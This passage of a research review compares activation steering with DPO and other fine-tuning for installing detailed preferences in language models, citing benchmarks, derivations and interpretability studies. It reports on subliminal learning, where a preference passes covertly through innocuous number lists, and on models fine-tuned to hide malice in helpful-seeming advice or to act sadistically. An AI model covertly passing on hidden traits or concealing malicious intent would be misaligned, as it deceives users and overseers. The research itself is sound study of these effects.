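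| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The first three trained vectors in the table are the cleanest comparison because they share the data and the form of the edit. The training objective makes a large difference, but whether it includes a preference loss isn't the main factor. Training a vector simply to imitate the answers with the concept scored far above BiPO and close to RePS, especially on the larger models. The difference of means scored low partly because it involves no training and partly because its data was slightly different. It comes from the original AxBench experiments, where the examples with and without the concept answered different instructions.

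The RePS rows compare different forms of edit trained on the same data with the same objective. On the 2B model, LoRA beat the single vector. On the 12B and 27B models, the vector beat both LoRA and LoReFT by a wide margin, although those edits had rank 4 and covered four layers. A larger space of edits contains better solutions in principle, but training may not find them. The researchers suggest that a wider search of the training settings might improve LoRA and LoReFT.

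Prompting still did best on every model above 2B. Zhengxuan Wu, first author of the RePS paper, says in the 2025 blog post *On representation steering* that newer methods have shown promise without a breakthrough. Wu also doubts the usual argument that vectors save computation, because a short steering prompt adds little to the total when the context is a few thousand tokens long. Vectors have a clearer advantage when a user tries to override an instruction. On 20 rules that the model had to follow despite such attempts, the RePS vector scored 0.87 on the 12B model, while a system prompt scored 0.43 or 0.17 depending on its position.

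AxBench doesn't test a ranking within a concept, since the rejected answer lacks the concept. If the concept were cheese, an answer about aged Gouda and one about fresh Feta could both get full scores. The RePS loss could therefore express a detailed ranking, but the data contain only a coarse one. RePS could train on pairs in which both answers mention cheese without any change to the method.

### Trained edits on accuracy tasks

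Input-dependent steering comes closest to ordinary fine-tuning on tasks with right answers. Adila and colleagues trained a small adapter after every block and tested the method on three sets of commonsense questions, two of mathematics problems and one of long nested list operations. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The method trained 0.04% of the parameters (0.02% on the largest model). ReFT, with a similar number of parameters, scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning.

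A version of the adapter with one fixed vector per layer came within 1.7 to 4.7 points. This is a modest loss for removing all direct dependence on the input, but it was uneven. On the list operations, full fine-tuning of Qwen 3 4B scored 77.1%, the rank-8 adapter 74.0% and the fixed vectors 65.3%. A rank-1 adapter scored only 63.6%, so one gate per layer did not help there. The extra dimensions of the edit mattered more than whether it depended on the input.

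Adila and colleagues also tested their prediction that steering and weight changes work better together. With a constraint that kept the two from learning the same directions, the combination scored best or tied for best in five of nine tests, but it led the next-best method by at most 0.6 points. A larger LoRA beat it by 5 points on one test. These tasks seldom seem to need the extra functions that the combination can represent.

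The adapter also worked outside multiple-choice questions. A judge preferred answers from Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned with the adapter, to those of GPT-4 Turbo 11.3% of the time, compared with 11.5% for full fine-tuning and 10.5% for the better of two LoRA settings. The standard errors are about half a point, so this test barely distinguishes the methods.

Vakada, Li and Ji went further with fixed vectors in *Label-Free Steering* (September 2026). They added one trainable vector of 3,584 numbers to the MLP output in each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, about 100,000 parameters in total, and froze everything else. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, without using correct answers. The model wrote 32 to 64 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned +1 if its answer matched the most common one and −1 otherwise. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

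| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Majority vote, no training | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Fixed vectors, majority answer as reward | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Fixed vectors, correct answer as reward | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, majority answer as reward | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, correct answer as reward | 87.9% | 85.1% |

On the general model, the fixed vectors reached 76.67%, almost the same as full fine-tuning with the same reward. Correct answers raised the score of full fine-tuning by another 10.9 points but did not improve the vectors' score. This looks like a limit on how much information a fixed vector can use, which is directly relevant to encoding fine-grained preferences.

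The result could also reflect memorisation, because training and testing used the same 500 problems. Full fine-tuning with correct answers trains 7.6 billion parameters, so it has far more capacity to memorise them than a method that trains 100,000. On the mathematics model, correct answers added only 1.3 points to full fine-tuning. Vakada and colleagues tested the vectors on 4,500 other problems, where the general model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9%. Testing the fully fine-tuned models on those problems too would show how much of the 10.9 points reflects better reasoning.

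Parameter count poorly predicted what training could achieve. A LoRA update with exactly as many parameters as the steering vectors scored 69.3% on the general model, and one with 200 times as many scored 75.6%. The small LoRA changed only the query matrices in half of the layers, so it differed from the vectors in location as well as form.

Vakada and colleagues explain such differences with a simple bound. Let g be the gradient of the objective over all possible changes, and let P project it onto the changes that a method can make. For a small enough step size η, the first step improves the objective by at least

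(η/2) ‖Pg‖².

If g = (3, 4), a method that can move only along the first axis has ‖Pg‖² = 9, and one that can move only along the second has 16, although each has a single parameter. The researchers trained a separate vector at each of nine layers and found that ‖Pg‖² predicted the order of the final accuracies with a rank correlation of 0.917. The same calculation could use a within-topic objective. A layer might have a large projected gradient for favouring cheese and a small one for placing C3 above C1.

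These accuracy tests don't measure preference order. Each problem has one right answer, and a vector that makes the model reason for longer or format its answers properly can help with thousands of problems at once. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, part of the vectors' gain came from answers that the official scoring program could now parse. There may be no similar change that helps with every preference among cheeses, because raising one option means lowering another.

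### Edits that change from token to token

Some methods compute a new edit at every token from a learned estimate of quality. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small network V to look at the model's internal state partway through an answer and predict the score that a separate reward model will give to the finished answer. As the model writes, the method improves its edit u by repeating

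u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

where s is the current state and α is the step size. V is nonlinear, so the direction of the edit can change with the state. In principle, V could learn a detailed ranking of cheeses and push towards a different one in each context.

RE-Control trains V on one score at a time. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, added a term that compares answers directly,

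−log σ( V(preferred) − V(rejected) ),

and another that keeps V's estimate for the model's own answer close to its estimate for the preferred one. They compared the result with DPO, using LoRA, on two collections of human preferences. One, SHP, contains pairs of Reddit comments, and the other, HH-RLHF, concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 favoured the model's answer over the one that people had preferred.

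| Data and model | DPO | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna 7B | 56.3% | 53.5% | 53.7% |
| SHP, Hermes 3 8B | 65.8% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna 7B | 81.2% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes 3 8B | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.6% |

DPO won all four comparisons, and 10 of 12 when two other judge models are included. Pref-CTRL got higher average scores from the reward model on HH-RLHF, but this measure favours Pref-CTRL because V was trained on that reward model's scores. On this evidence, a very flexible edit that used the same pairs and an extra reward model still fell slightly short of a weight update. The difference could come from inaccuracy in V or from the search for u, so it doesn't establish a limit on what such edits can express.

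Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, avoided gradient training altogether when building their edit. They used sparse autoencoders to describe both prompts and responses as sets of features, then computed a table with entries

A_ij = (1/N) Σ_k g_i(x_k) [ r_j(y_k⁺) − r_j(y_k⁻) ].

Here g_i is 1 when feature i is unusually common in the prompt and 0 otherwise, r_j is the share of response tokens on which feature j is active, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. Each row is in effect a difference of means for one kind of prompt. For a new prompt, the method adds the rows for the prompt's 32 most common features and weakens the 16 response features with the lowest totals wherever they are active.

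The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-4o scored the resulting conversations on MT-Bench.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |
| Same features for every prompt | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 |
| One dense direction | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
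| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 |

Choosing features for each prompt helped, since editing the same features every time made all three models worse. DSPA matched DPO on the Gemma models but was well behind on Qwen. The DPO baseline may be weak. It lowered both Gemma models' scores on AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers, and Wedgwood and colleagues say they tuned it only lightly. With just 250 preference pairs, DSPA beat DPO on all three models, although the gap on the smallest was only 0.04.

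This kind of averaging seems to favor features that manage the conversation over features that carry content. Wedgwood and colleagues examined the 50 response features that the table most often marks for weakening in Gemma 2 9B. A language model classed 34 of them as managing the conversation, for example through filler phrases or polite openings, and only 5 as carrying content. In a random sample of 50 features, it classed 15 as managing the conversation and 18 as carrying content. On the first turn of MT-Bench, every feature that DSPA weakened was among the 50 most often marked.

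Averaging should capture broad preferences better than narrow ones. People may dislike filler in answers on every subject, so the effect of that preference adds up across thousands of pairs. A preference for aged over fresh cheese appears in few pairs and may reverse in others. DSPA could represent it because its rows depend on the prompt, but the entry would be small and would seldom be among the lowest 16.

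### Fitting a whole set of preferences

The experiment closest to installing a full ranking uses fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to replace a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to represent the public. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, including age, occupation, income and state of residence, and randomly assigned each profile a political party. Llama then played each citizen and voted for one of two outcomes.

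The questions covered 373 outcomes. The project's published examples include receiving a kayak, a rise in interest rates and AI systems gaining citizenship in Japan. The researchers sampled 12,746 of the roughly 69,000 possible pairs and used 10,196 for training and 2,550 for testing. The target p for each pair was the share of citizens who voted for the first outcome.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give its answers the same probabilities, using the loss

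−p log P(o₁) − (1 − p) log P(o₂)

where P(o₁) and P(o₂) are the model's probabilities for the tokens that stand for the two outcomes. A second loss penalised changes in the model's activations on ordinary instructions, to preserve its other abilities. Training ran for two passes through the data, and the output layer stayed frozen.

This objective fits degrees of preference more directly than DPO does. If four of six citizens choose the first outcome, p is 0.67 and the loss is lowest when the model also chooses it 67% of the time. With six DPO pairs split the same way, the loss is lowest when the model's log-odds of choosing the first outcome rise by log(2)/β. A model that starts at 50% would then choose it 67% of the time when β = 1 but 99.9% of the time when β = 0.1, so the two objectives give the same preference order but can give very different strengths.

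The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. The training questions hadn't included these pairs, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of answers. The simplest explanation is that it acquired a fairly consistent value for each outcome. The new preferences also carried over to free-form answers to some extent. The model named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of these answers, down from 36.6% before training.

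The task is easier than it may sound because Mazeika and colleagues held out questions rather than outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The 90.6% therefore measures how well the model fills in missing comparisons between outcomes already seen in training. A preference for aged cheese should also extend to a cheese that never appeared in training, but this experiment doesn't test that.

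The overall score could also hide failures on close comparisons. Suppose 18.8% of the test questions were near ties. A model that guessed on those and answered all the others correctly would also score 90.6% (81.2% + 9.4%). With only six votes per question, the majority label is unreliable when opinion is nearly even. If 60% of all possible simulated citizens favoured one outcome, a sample of six would produce a majority for the other about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time.

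In this experiment, a larger model simulating citizens produced the ranking, and the training data gave it as pairwise comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues suggest representation engineering, a family of methods that includes activation steering, for future work. They didn't test a steered version, so the success of fine-tuning here doesn't show that steering can't achieve the same result.

### The order of near alternatives

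Few researchers have used steering to encode preferences this detailed. A 2025 survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, counts 10 papers that control language or style and 64 that try to control high-level behavior such as honesty or harmfulness, 56 of them successfully.

Several of the benchmarks contain data suited to testing fine-grained preferences. SHP and UltraFeedback pair two answers to the same prompt, and these can be close in subject and quality. But the tests generate one new answer and ask a judge how good it is, so a model could score well by being polite and complete, regardless of which original answer it would have chosen. Ashrafi and colleagues also tested on Nectar, a dataset with several ranked answers to each prompt, but again measured only a win rate, which rose from 30.7% with RE-Control to 32.3% with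 Pref-CTRL according to one judge. They could have used the rankings by comparing them with the order of V's estimates.

Only the utility-control experiment scores choices across a whole set of options, and its published accuracy combines close pairs with distant ones. Some of its outcomes, such as different sums of money and different kinds of gift, would allow a finer test. Splitting the 2,550 test questions by topic and by the size of the assembly's majority would show whether training taught the model the order of similar options.

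The same loss would also allow a fair comparison with steering. A researcher could use it to train a fixed vector, a low-rank edit to the activations and a LoRA update on the same pairs, then test each one on cheeses left out of those pairs.

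## Analyses of trained models: whether training adds more than a direction

Preference pairs can describe a detailed ranking, but a model trained on them may not learn all of it. If DPO in practice adds much the same vector to every activation, a trained model has the same limits as a steered one, no matter how detailed its training data is. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing a model's activations before and after training.

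### The argument that DPO installs a vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO does work this way. Their derivation covers a single next token. Let h be the activation after the final layer, and let d = u_w − u_l be the output vector of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one. As in derivation two, the log-odds of the preferred token over the rejected one are d·h. If r is the same quantity in the frozen copy of the model, the DPO loss becomes

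L = −log σ( β(d·h − r) )

and its gradient with respect to h is

∇L = −β [ 1 − σ( β(d·h − r) ) ] d.

Everything in front of d is a single number, so gradient descent on h moves it along d whatever the prompt.

This is correct for one pair of tokens, but the direction d changes from pair to pair. Suppose the output vectors for "Gouda", "Brie" and "Feta" are perpendicular and equally long. The directions for Gouda over Feta and Brie over Feta then have a cosine of 0.5, while those for Gouda over Brie and Brie over Feta have a cosine of −0.5. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) make the same objection in *MetaSteer*, and add that for whole answers the identity is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. Raina and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the combined update lies in the span of all the pairs' directions and has low rank if those directions cluster around a few behaviors.

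Training also changes the weights instead of changing h directly. In the simplest case h = Wx, where x is a fixed vector representing the prompt. One step of gradient descent on W then changes the activation for a new prompt x by

Δh(x) = η Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ·x) dᵢ

where the sum runs over the training pairs, η is the step size and cᵢ is the size of the number in front of dᵢ in the gradient. A pair counts for more when its prompt resembles the new one. This edit depends on the input, so it could favor Gouda for the sandwich and Feta for the Greek salad.

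However, the model learns preferences that hold in every context much faster than those that vary by context. Suppose the sandwich prompt is represented by (3, 1, 0) and the salad prompt by (3, 0, 1). Each has a dot product of 10 with itself and 9 with the other. If both training pairs favor Gouda over Feta, each prompt shifts 10 + 9 = 19 units towards Gouda. If the salad pair favors Feta instead, the sandwich prompt shifts only 10 − 9 = 1 unit towards Gouda, and the salad prompt shifts 1 unit towards Feta. DPO's effect could therefore look like a single direction even when the data contain finer preferences.

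### How uniform the shifts are

Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two collections of general preferences about chatbot answers. They subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the trained model's on each held-out prompt, then averaged these shifts across prompts to get one vector, v⋆. Most of the individual shifts had a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96 with v⋆. In a singular value decomposition, which breaks the set of shifts into perpendicular directions, the second direction was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first.

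In behavioral tests, moving the original model's activations along the preferred-minus-rejected direction improved ratings of its answers and reduced toxicity, but larger shifts made the answers drift from the request. Subtracting v⋆ from the trained model's activations almost restored the original behavior.

This is good evidence that one direction accounts for most of what DPO did here. But a cosine of 0.94 leaves a perpendicular part about a third as long as the whole shift (√(1 − 0.94²) = 0.34), which is large enough to encode preferences that vary with the prompt. The training data covered preferences for helpful and harmless answers, which apply to almost every prompt and so are the kind most likely to produce a common shift. The study also doesn't compare this model with one fine-tuned on something unrelated to preferences, which might shift all its activations in one direction too.

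Cosines also don't measure size. Two shifts of length 1 and 3 along the same line have a cosine of 1, and Raina and colleagues describe the result as α(x)v⋆, where α(x) can vary with the prompt. A gated push has this form, and it reversed the order of the three cheese tasks in the earlier example. Even a fixed vector can rank output tokens, as derivation two showed. So finding that training moves activations along one line doesn't show that the model learned only a broad preference.

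Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train a low-rank change to the attention matrices on pairs pooled from many concepts, with the concept included in the input. On AxBench, this method scored 1.55 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting. The average activation shift agreed with a contrastive steering vector more closely for some concepts than for others. Training therefore seems to have added more than one direction, although a fixed vector that made the model follow the named concept more closely might also produce different shifts in later layers.

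### A preference passed on through numbers

The vector account also explains some results of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it. In the best-known example, a "teacher" model prompted to love owls writes lists of numbers. A "student", which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on the lists and comes to prefer owls too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied this mostly with a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B. They removed anything that might refer to cats from the teacher's lists and trained the student on 10,000 examples with rank-8 LoRA. They tested the model with 50 questions, such as one asking for its favorite animal in a single word. The share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7% over six training runs.

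The teacher vector is the average activation under the cat prompt minus the average under a neutral one. The student vector is the average activation after training minus the average before. The cosine similarity between the two rose during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 when the student was trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Blank and colleagues then intervened on each vector.

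| Intervention | Effect on the preference for cats |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the prompted teacher writes | Student learns almost none of it |
| Add the teacher vector to a teacher without the cat prompt | Student learns it |
| Add the student vector to the original model | Preference rises considerably |
| Undo the trained student's shift along the student vector | Over half of it disappears |

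The vector explains most but not all of the effect. On Qwen, adding the student vector didn't fully reproduce the trained preference, and undoing the shift didn't fully remove it. Blank and colleagues intervened at every layer in both tests, which is a stronger edit than adding a vector at one layer. They also found that adding the teacher vector at a single token position improved the original model's predictions of the teacher's numbers by about 32% as much as the cat prompt did.

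Results were similar when the teacher's preference for cats came from fine-tuning on 400 questions and answers. Its students named cats only 19.2% of the time. Adding the student vector to the original model produced 58% of that preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

Some prompts had no effective vector. Steering never produced the desired answer for four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and students didn't learn to prefer any of those four. Across all the animals, steering success and training success correlated at 0.75. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but students learned the preference only when training lasted ten epochs instead of two.

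Blank and colleagues take this as evidence that students learn a preference only when a vector can encode it. The correlation supports that, but the students trained on the raccoon teacher's numbers may still have learned other effects of its prompt that questions about favorite animals can't detect. A related experiment suggests this, because the student learned a random vector used to steer its teacher even though the vector had no recognisable meaning.

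With full fine-tuning, none of the three models tested learned to prefer the target animal from the numbers. Students of steered teachers still learned the steering vector, but more weakly and less consistently than with LoRA, so the close match to one vector may come partly from LoRA. The preference also didn't transfer under ordinary gradient descent. It needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately.

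### Steered and prompted teachers

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) later found a sharper limit by comparing two kinds of teacher on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One had a prompt about loving an animal, and the other had a steering vector for the animal at one layer. Both passed on the preference. After training on a prompted teacher's numbers, Llama named the target animal almost every time.

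Students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, in that their average shift in activations was most similar to it at the layer where the teacher was steered. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, even when they had learned the preference as well or better.

That comparison alone doesn't rule out a vector in the prompted case. Hadley and Gultepe made their animal vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues made theirs from the cat prompt's effect on number tasks. A student could have learned a vector of the second kind that doesn't resemble the first kind.

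In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained a single vector directly on the numbers. When steered teachers generated the numbers, this vector transferred the preference more strongly than LoRA did. With numbers from prompted teachers, it did not do so reliably, although LoRA had learned the preference from the same data. Both methods used the same data and objective, so the difference comes from the form of the edit or from how well training worked.

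They added the trained vector at only one layer, the same one they had used for the steered teachers. A prompt changes the activations at every layer and alters what the model attends to, so adding vectors at another layer, or at several layers together, might have worked. The two studies' results are compatible if a prompted preference lies mostly along one direction at each layer but needs changes at more than one layer. Training vectors at all layers on the prompted data would test this.

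### Toxic neurons and a toxic direction

Toxicity offers a more direct test of DPO. The 2024 workshop paper *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* found that deactivating the most toxic neurons explained only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. An early explanation had been that DPO lowered toxicity mainly by making the model avoid a few neurons that write toxic content into the residual stream.

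*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version of the analysis, with lower figures. The researchers trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They used a probe to find a toxicity direction and picked the 256 neurons whose outputs pointed most closely along it. They then set those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. The table gives toxicity scores on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

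| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Four groups of neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Changing the toxic neurons reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues found that DPO makes small changes to neurons throughout the network. Just over half of the neurons shift away from the toxicity direction and the rest shift towards it, with a net reduction. The four groups in the last row contain the neurons that shifted away, sorted by whether they write along or against the direction and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups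 together reproduced most or all of DPO's effect.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a few neurons are responsible, but it is not evidence against a single direction, because many small changes can add up to one vector. Subtracting the probe direction at the final layer, with the same strength at every token, gave 70% of DPO's toxicity reduction on GPT-2, 63% on Llama, 94% on Gemma and 50% on Mistral. It was somewhat worse than DPO for language quality, especially on Llama. The direction came from a separate dataset of comments labelled toxic or not, so a vector made from DPO's own pairs might have done better.

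The neuron experiment supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues set each changed neuron to one average activation for all prompts, so their edit couldn't reproduce how DPO's changes vary from prompt to prompt. It still lowered toxicity about as much as DPO, though it reduced the overlap between the model's text and reference sentences. Encoding a preference for less toxic text evidently requires little prompt-specific adjustment, at least on prompts chosen because they provoke toxic replies.

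### Preference probes on fine-tuned models

Probes can check whether training adds a constant shift. Such a shift would leave the old probe's ranking of the tasks unchanged (see derivation one), so the probe should miss any change in the trained model's preferences.

Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to 11 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned with LoRA to have different characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving ones. For all 11 characters, the probe predicted the fine-tuned model's utilities better than a baseline that used the original model's utilities.

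The clearest case is a character trained to hide malice in advice that seems helpful. The character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, but at 0.25 with the probe's readings. A constant shift at the probed layer would have left the readings close to the original preferences, so fine-tuning must have changed the readings by different amounts for different tasks. Smaller improvements for other characters are weaker evidence, because the researchers used the best of five layers for each character and a probe's scores can be less noisy than fitted utilities. A fixed vector at an earlier layer could also produce uneven changes at the probed layer.

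On a much larger model, the probe didn't transfer. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist. Half of the examples showed sadistic behavior, and the other half gave harmful medical and financial advice. The model then chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs that offered one. The ordinary model's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the ordinary model's. Each probe worked on its own model, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71.

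Gilg and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gave the model a preference structure at least partly distinct from the original. A probe trained on the sadist still recovered its preferences along some direction, so the result is stronger evidence against a shared direction than against linear preferences in general. The result also covers only one character on one model. The Llama and Qwen experiments differ in model size, architecture and training data, any of which could explain why the probe transferred in one but not the other.

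### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) followed a direction found before any preference training. They looked in Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The direction is the average activation after the text that satisfies the rule minus the average before it, measured once the assistant has discovered the rule. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less on mathematics problems.

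They then trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to pick one particular word from lists of four or five. Training raised the preferred word's share of choices from 27% to 88%. To measure each word's internal value, they placed it in the assistant's answer and averaged the reading along the axis. The preferred word had the highest value in 21% of lists before training and 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the preferred word's value rose about 24 times as much as the control words' values.

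A constant vector added to every token would have raised all the words by roughly the same amount, so DPO's effect depended on the word. It could still be a gated push that is strong for "grapefruit" and nearly zero for the rest. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether a single trained vector could reproduce the new choices.

The value axis also explains little about how the model chooses. The model chose the preferred word 61 percentage points more often, but the word had the highest value only 15 points more often. In ten of the models, the word's value hardly changed when it appeared in the user's list. Steering the word in that position along the value axis didn't make the original model choose it more often either. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable a word is. This confidence also affected other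 work. When asked to use its preferred word in the names in its code, a model wrote fewer comments.

They did find a second direction that behaved more like a preference. It contrasts the paragraph written after the first positive feedback with the one before it. After DPO, the preferred word ranked higher along this direction in the user's list and in the answer. Steering a word in the list along it raised the original model's choice rate from 37.7% to 44.1%, so even this direction gave far less control than DPO.

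### Order in what the vector leaves out

Broad preferences, such as avoiding toxic text or giving answers that people generally rate highly, come closest to a single direction. A liking for one animal also fits a single direction fairly well when the teacher was steered, though the evidence is mixed for prompted teachers. The fine-tuned characters and preferred words don't fit a constant shift at the layer where researchers measured them, but they may fit one direction whose strength varies.

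None of these studies measured the ranking of options within a topic after removing the main direction. A change in that ranking would be easy to miss, for example, if DPO had the same effect as the second intervention in the six-task example, which reversed the order of the cheese tasks and raised their average utility by 1.0.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | Cheese chosen over mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
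| Before DPO | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 54% |
| After DPO | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Average change only | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 84% |
| DPO without the average change | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 54% |

Adding the average change to the original model reproduces all of the new preference for cheese, and removing it from the trained model eliminates that preference. However, the trained model's new ranking, with C3 first, is entirely in the part of the change that the average leaves out. Someone using only the tests applied to cats and toxicity would wrongly conclude that one vector explains everything.

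Some experiments already contain the data for a first check. Blank and colleagues counted how often each student named its target animal, and the same one-word answers would show whether the order of the other animals changed. Jiang and colleagues have a reading for every word in each list but report only which word came first or last. A stronger test would train a model on pairs that reverse an order within a topic, subtract the average shift, and check whether the reversal survives.
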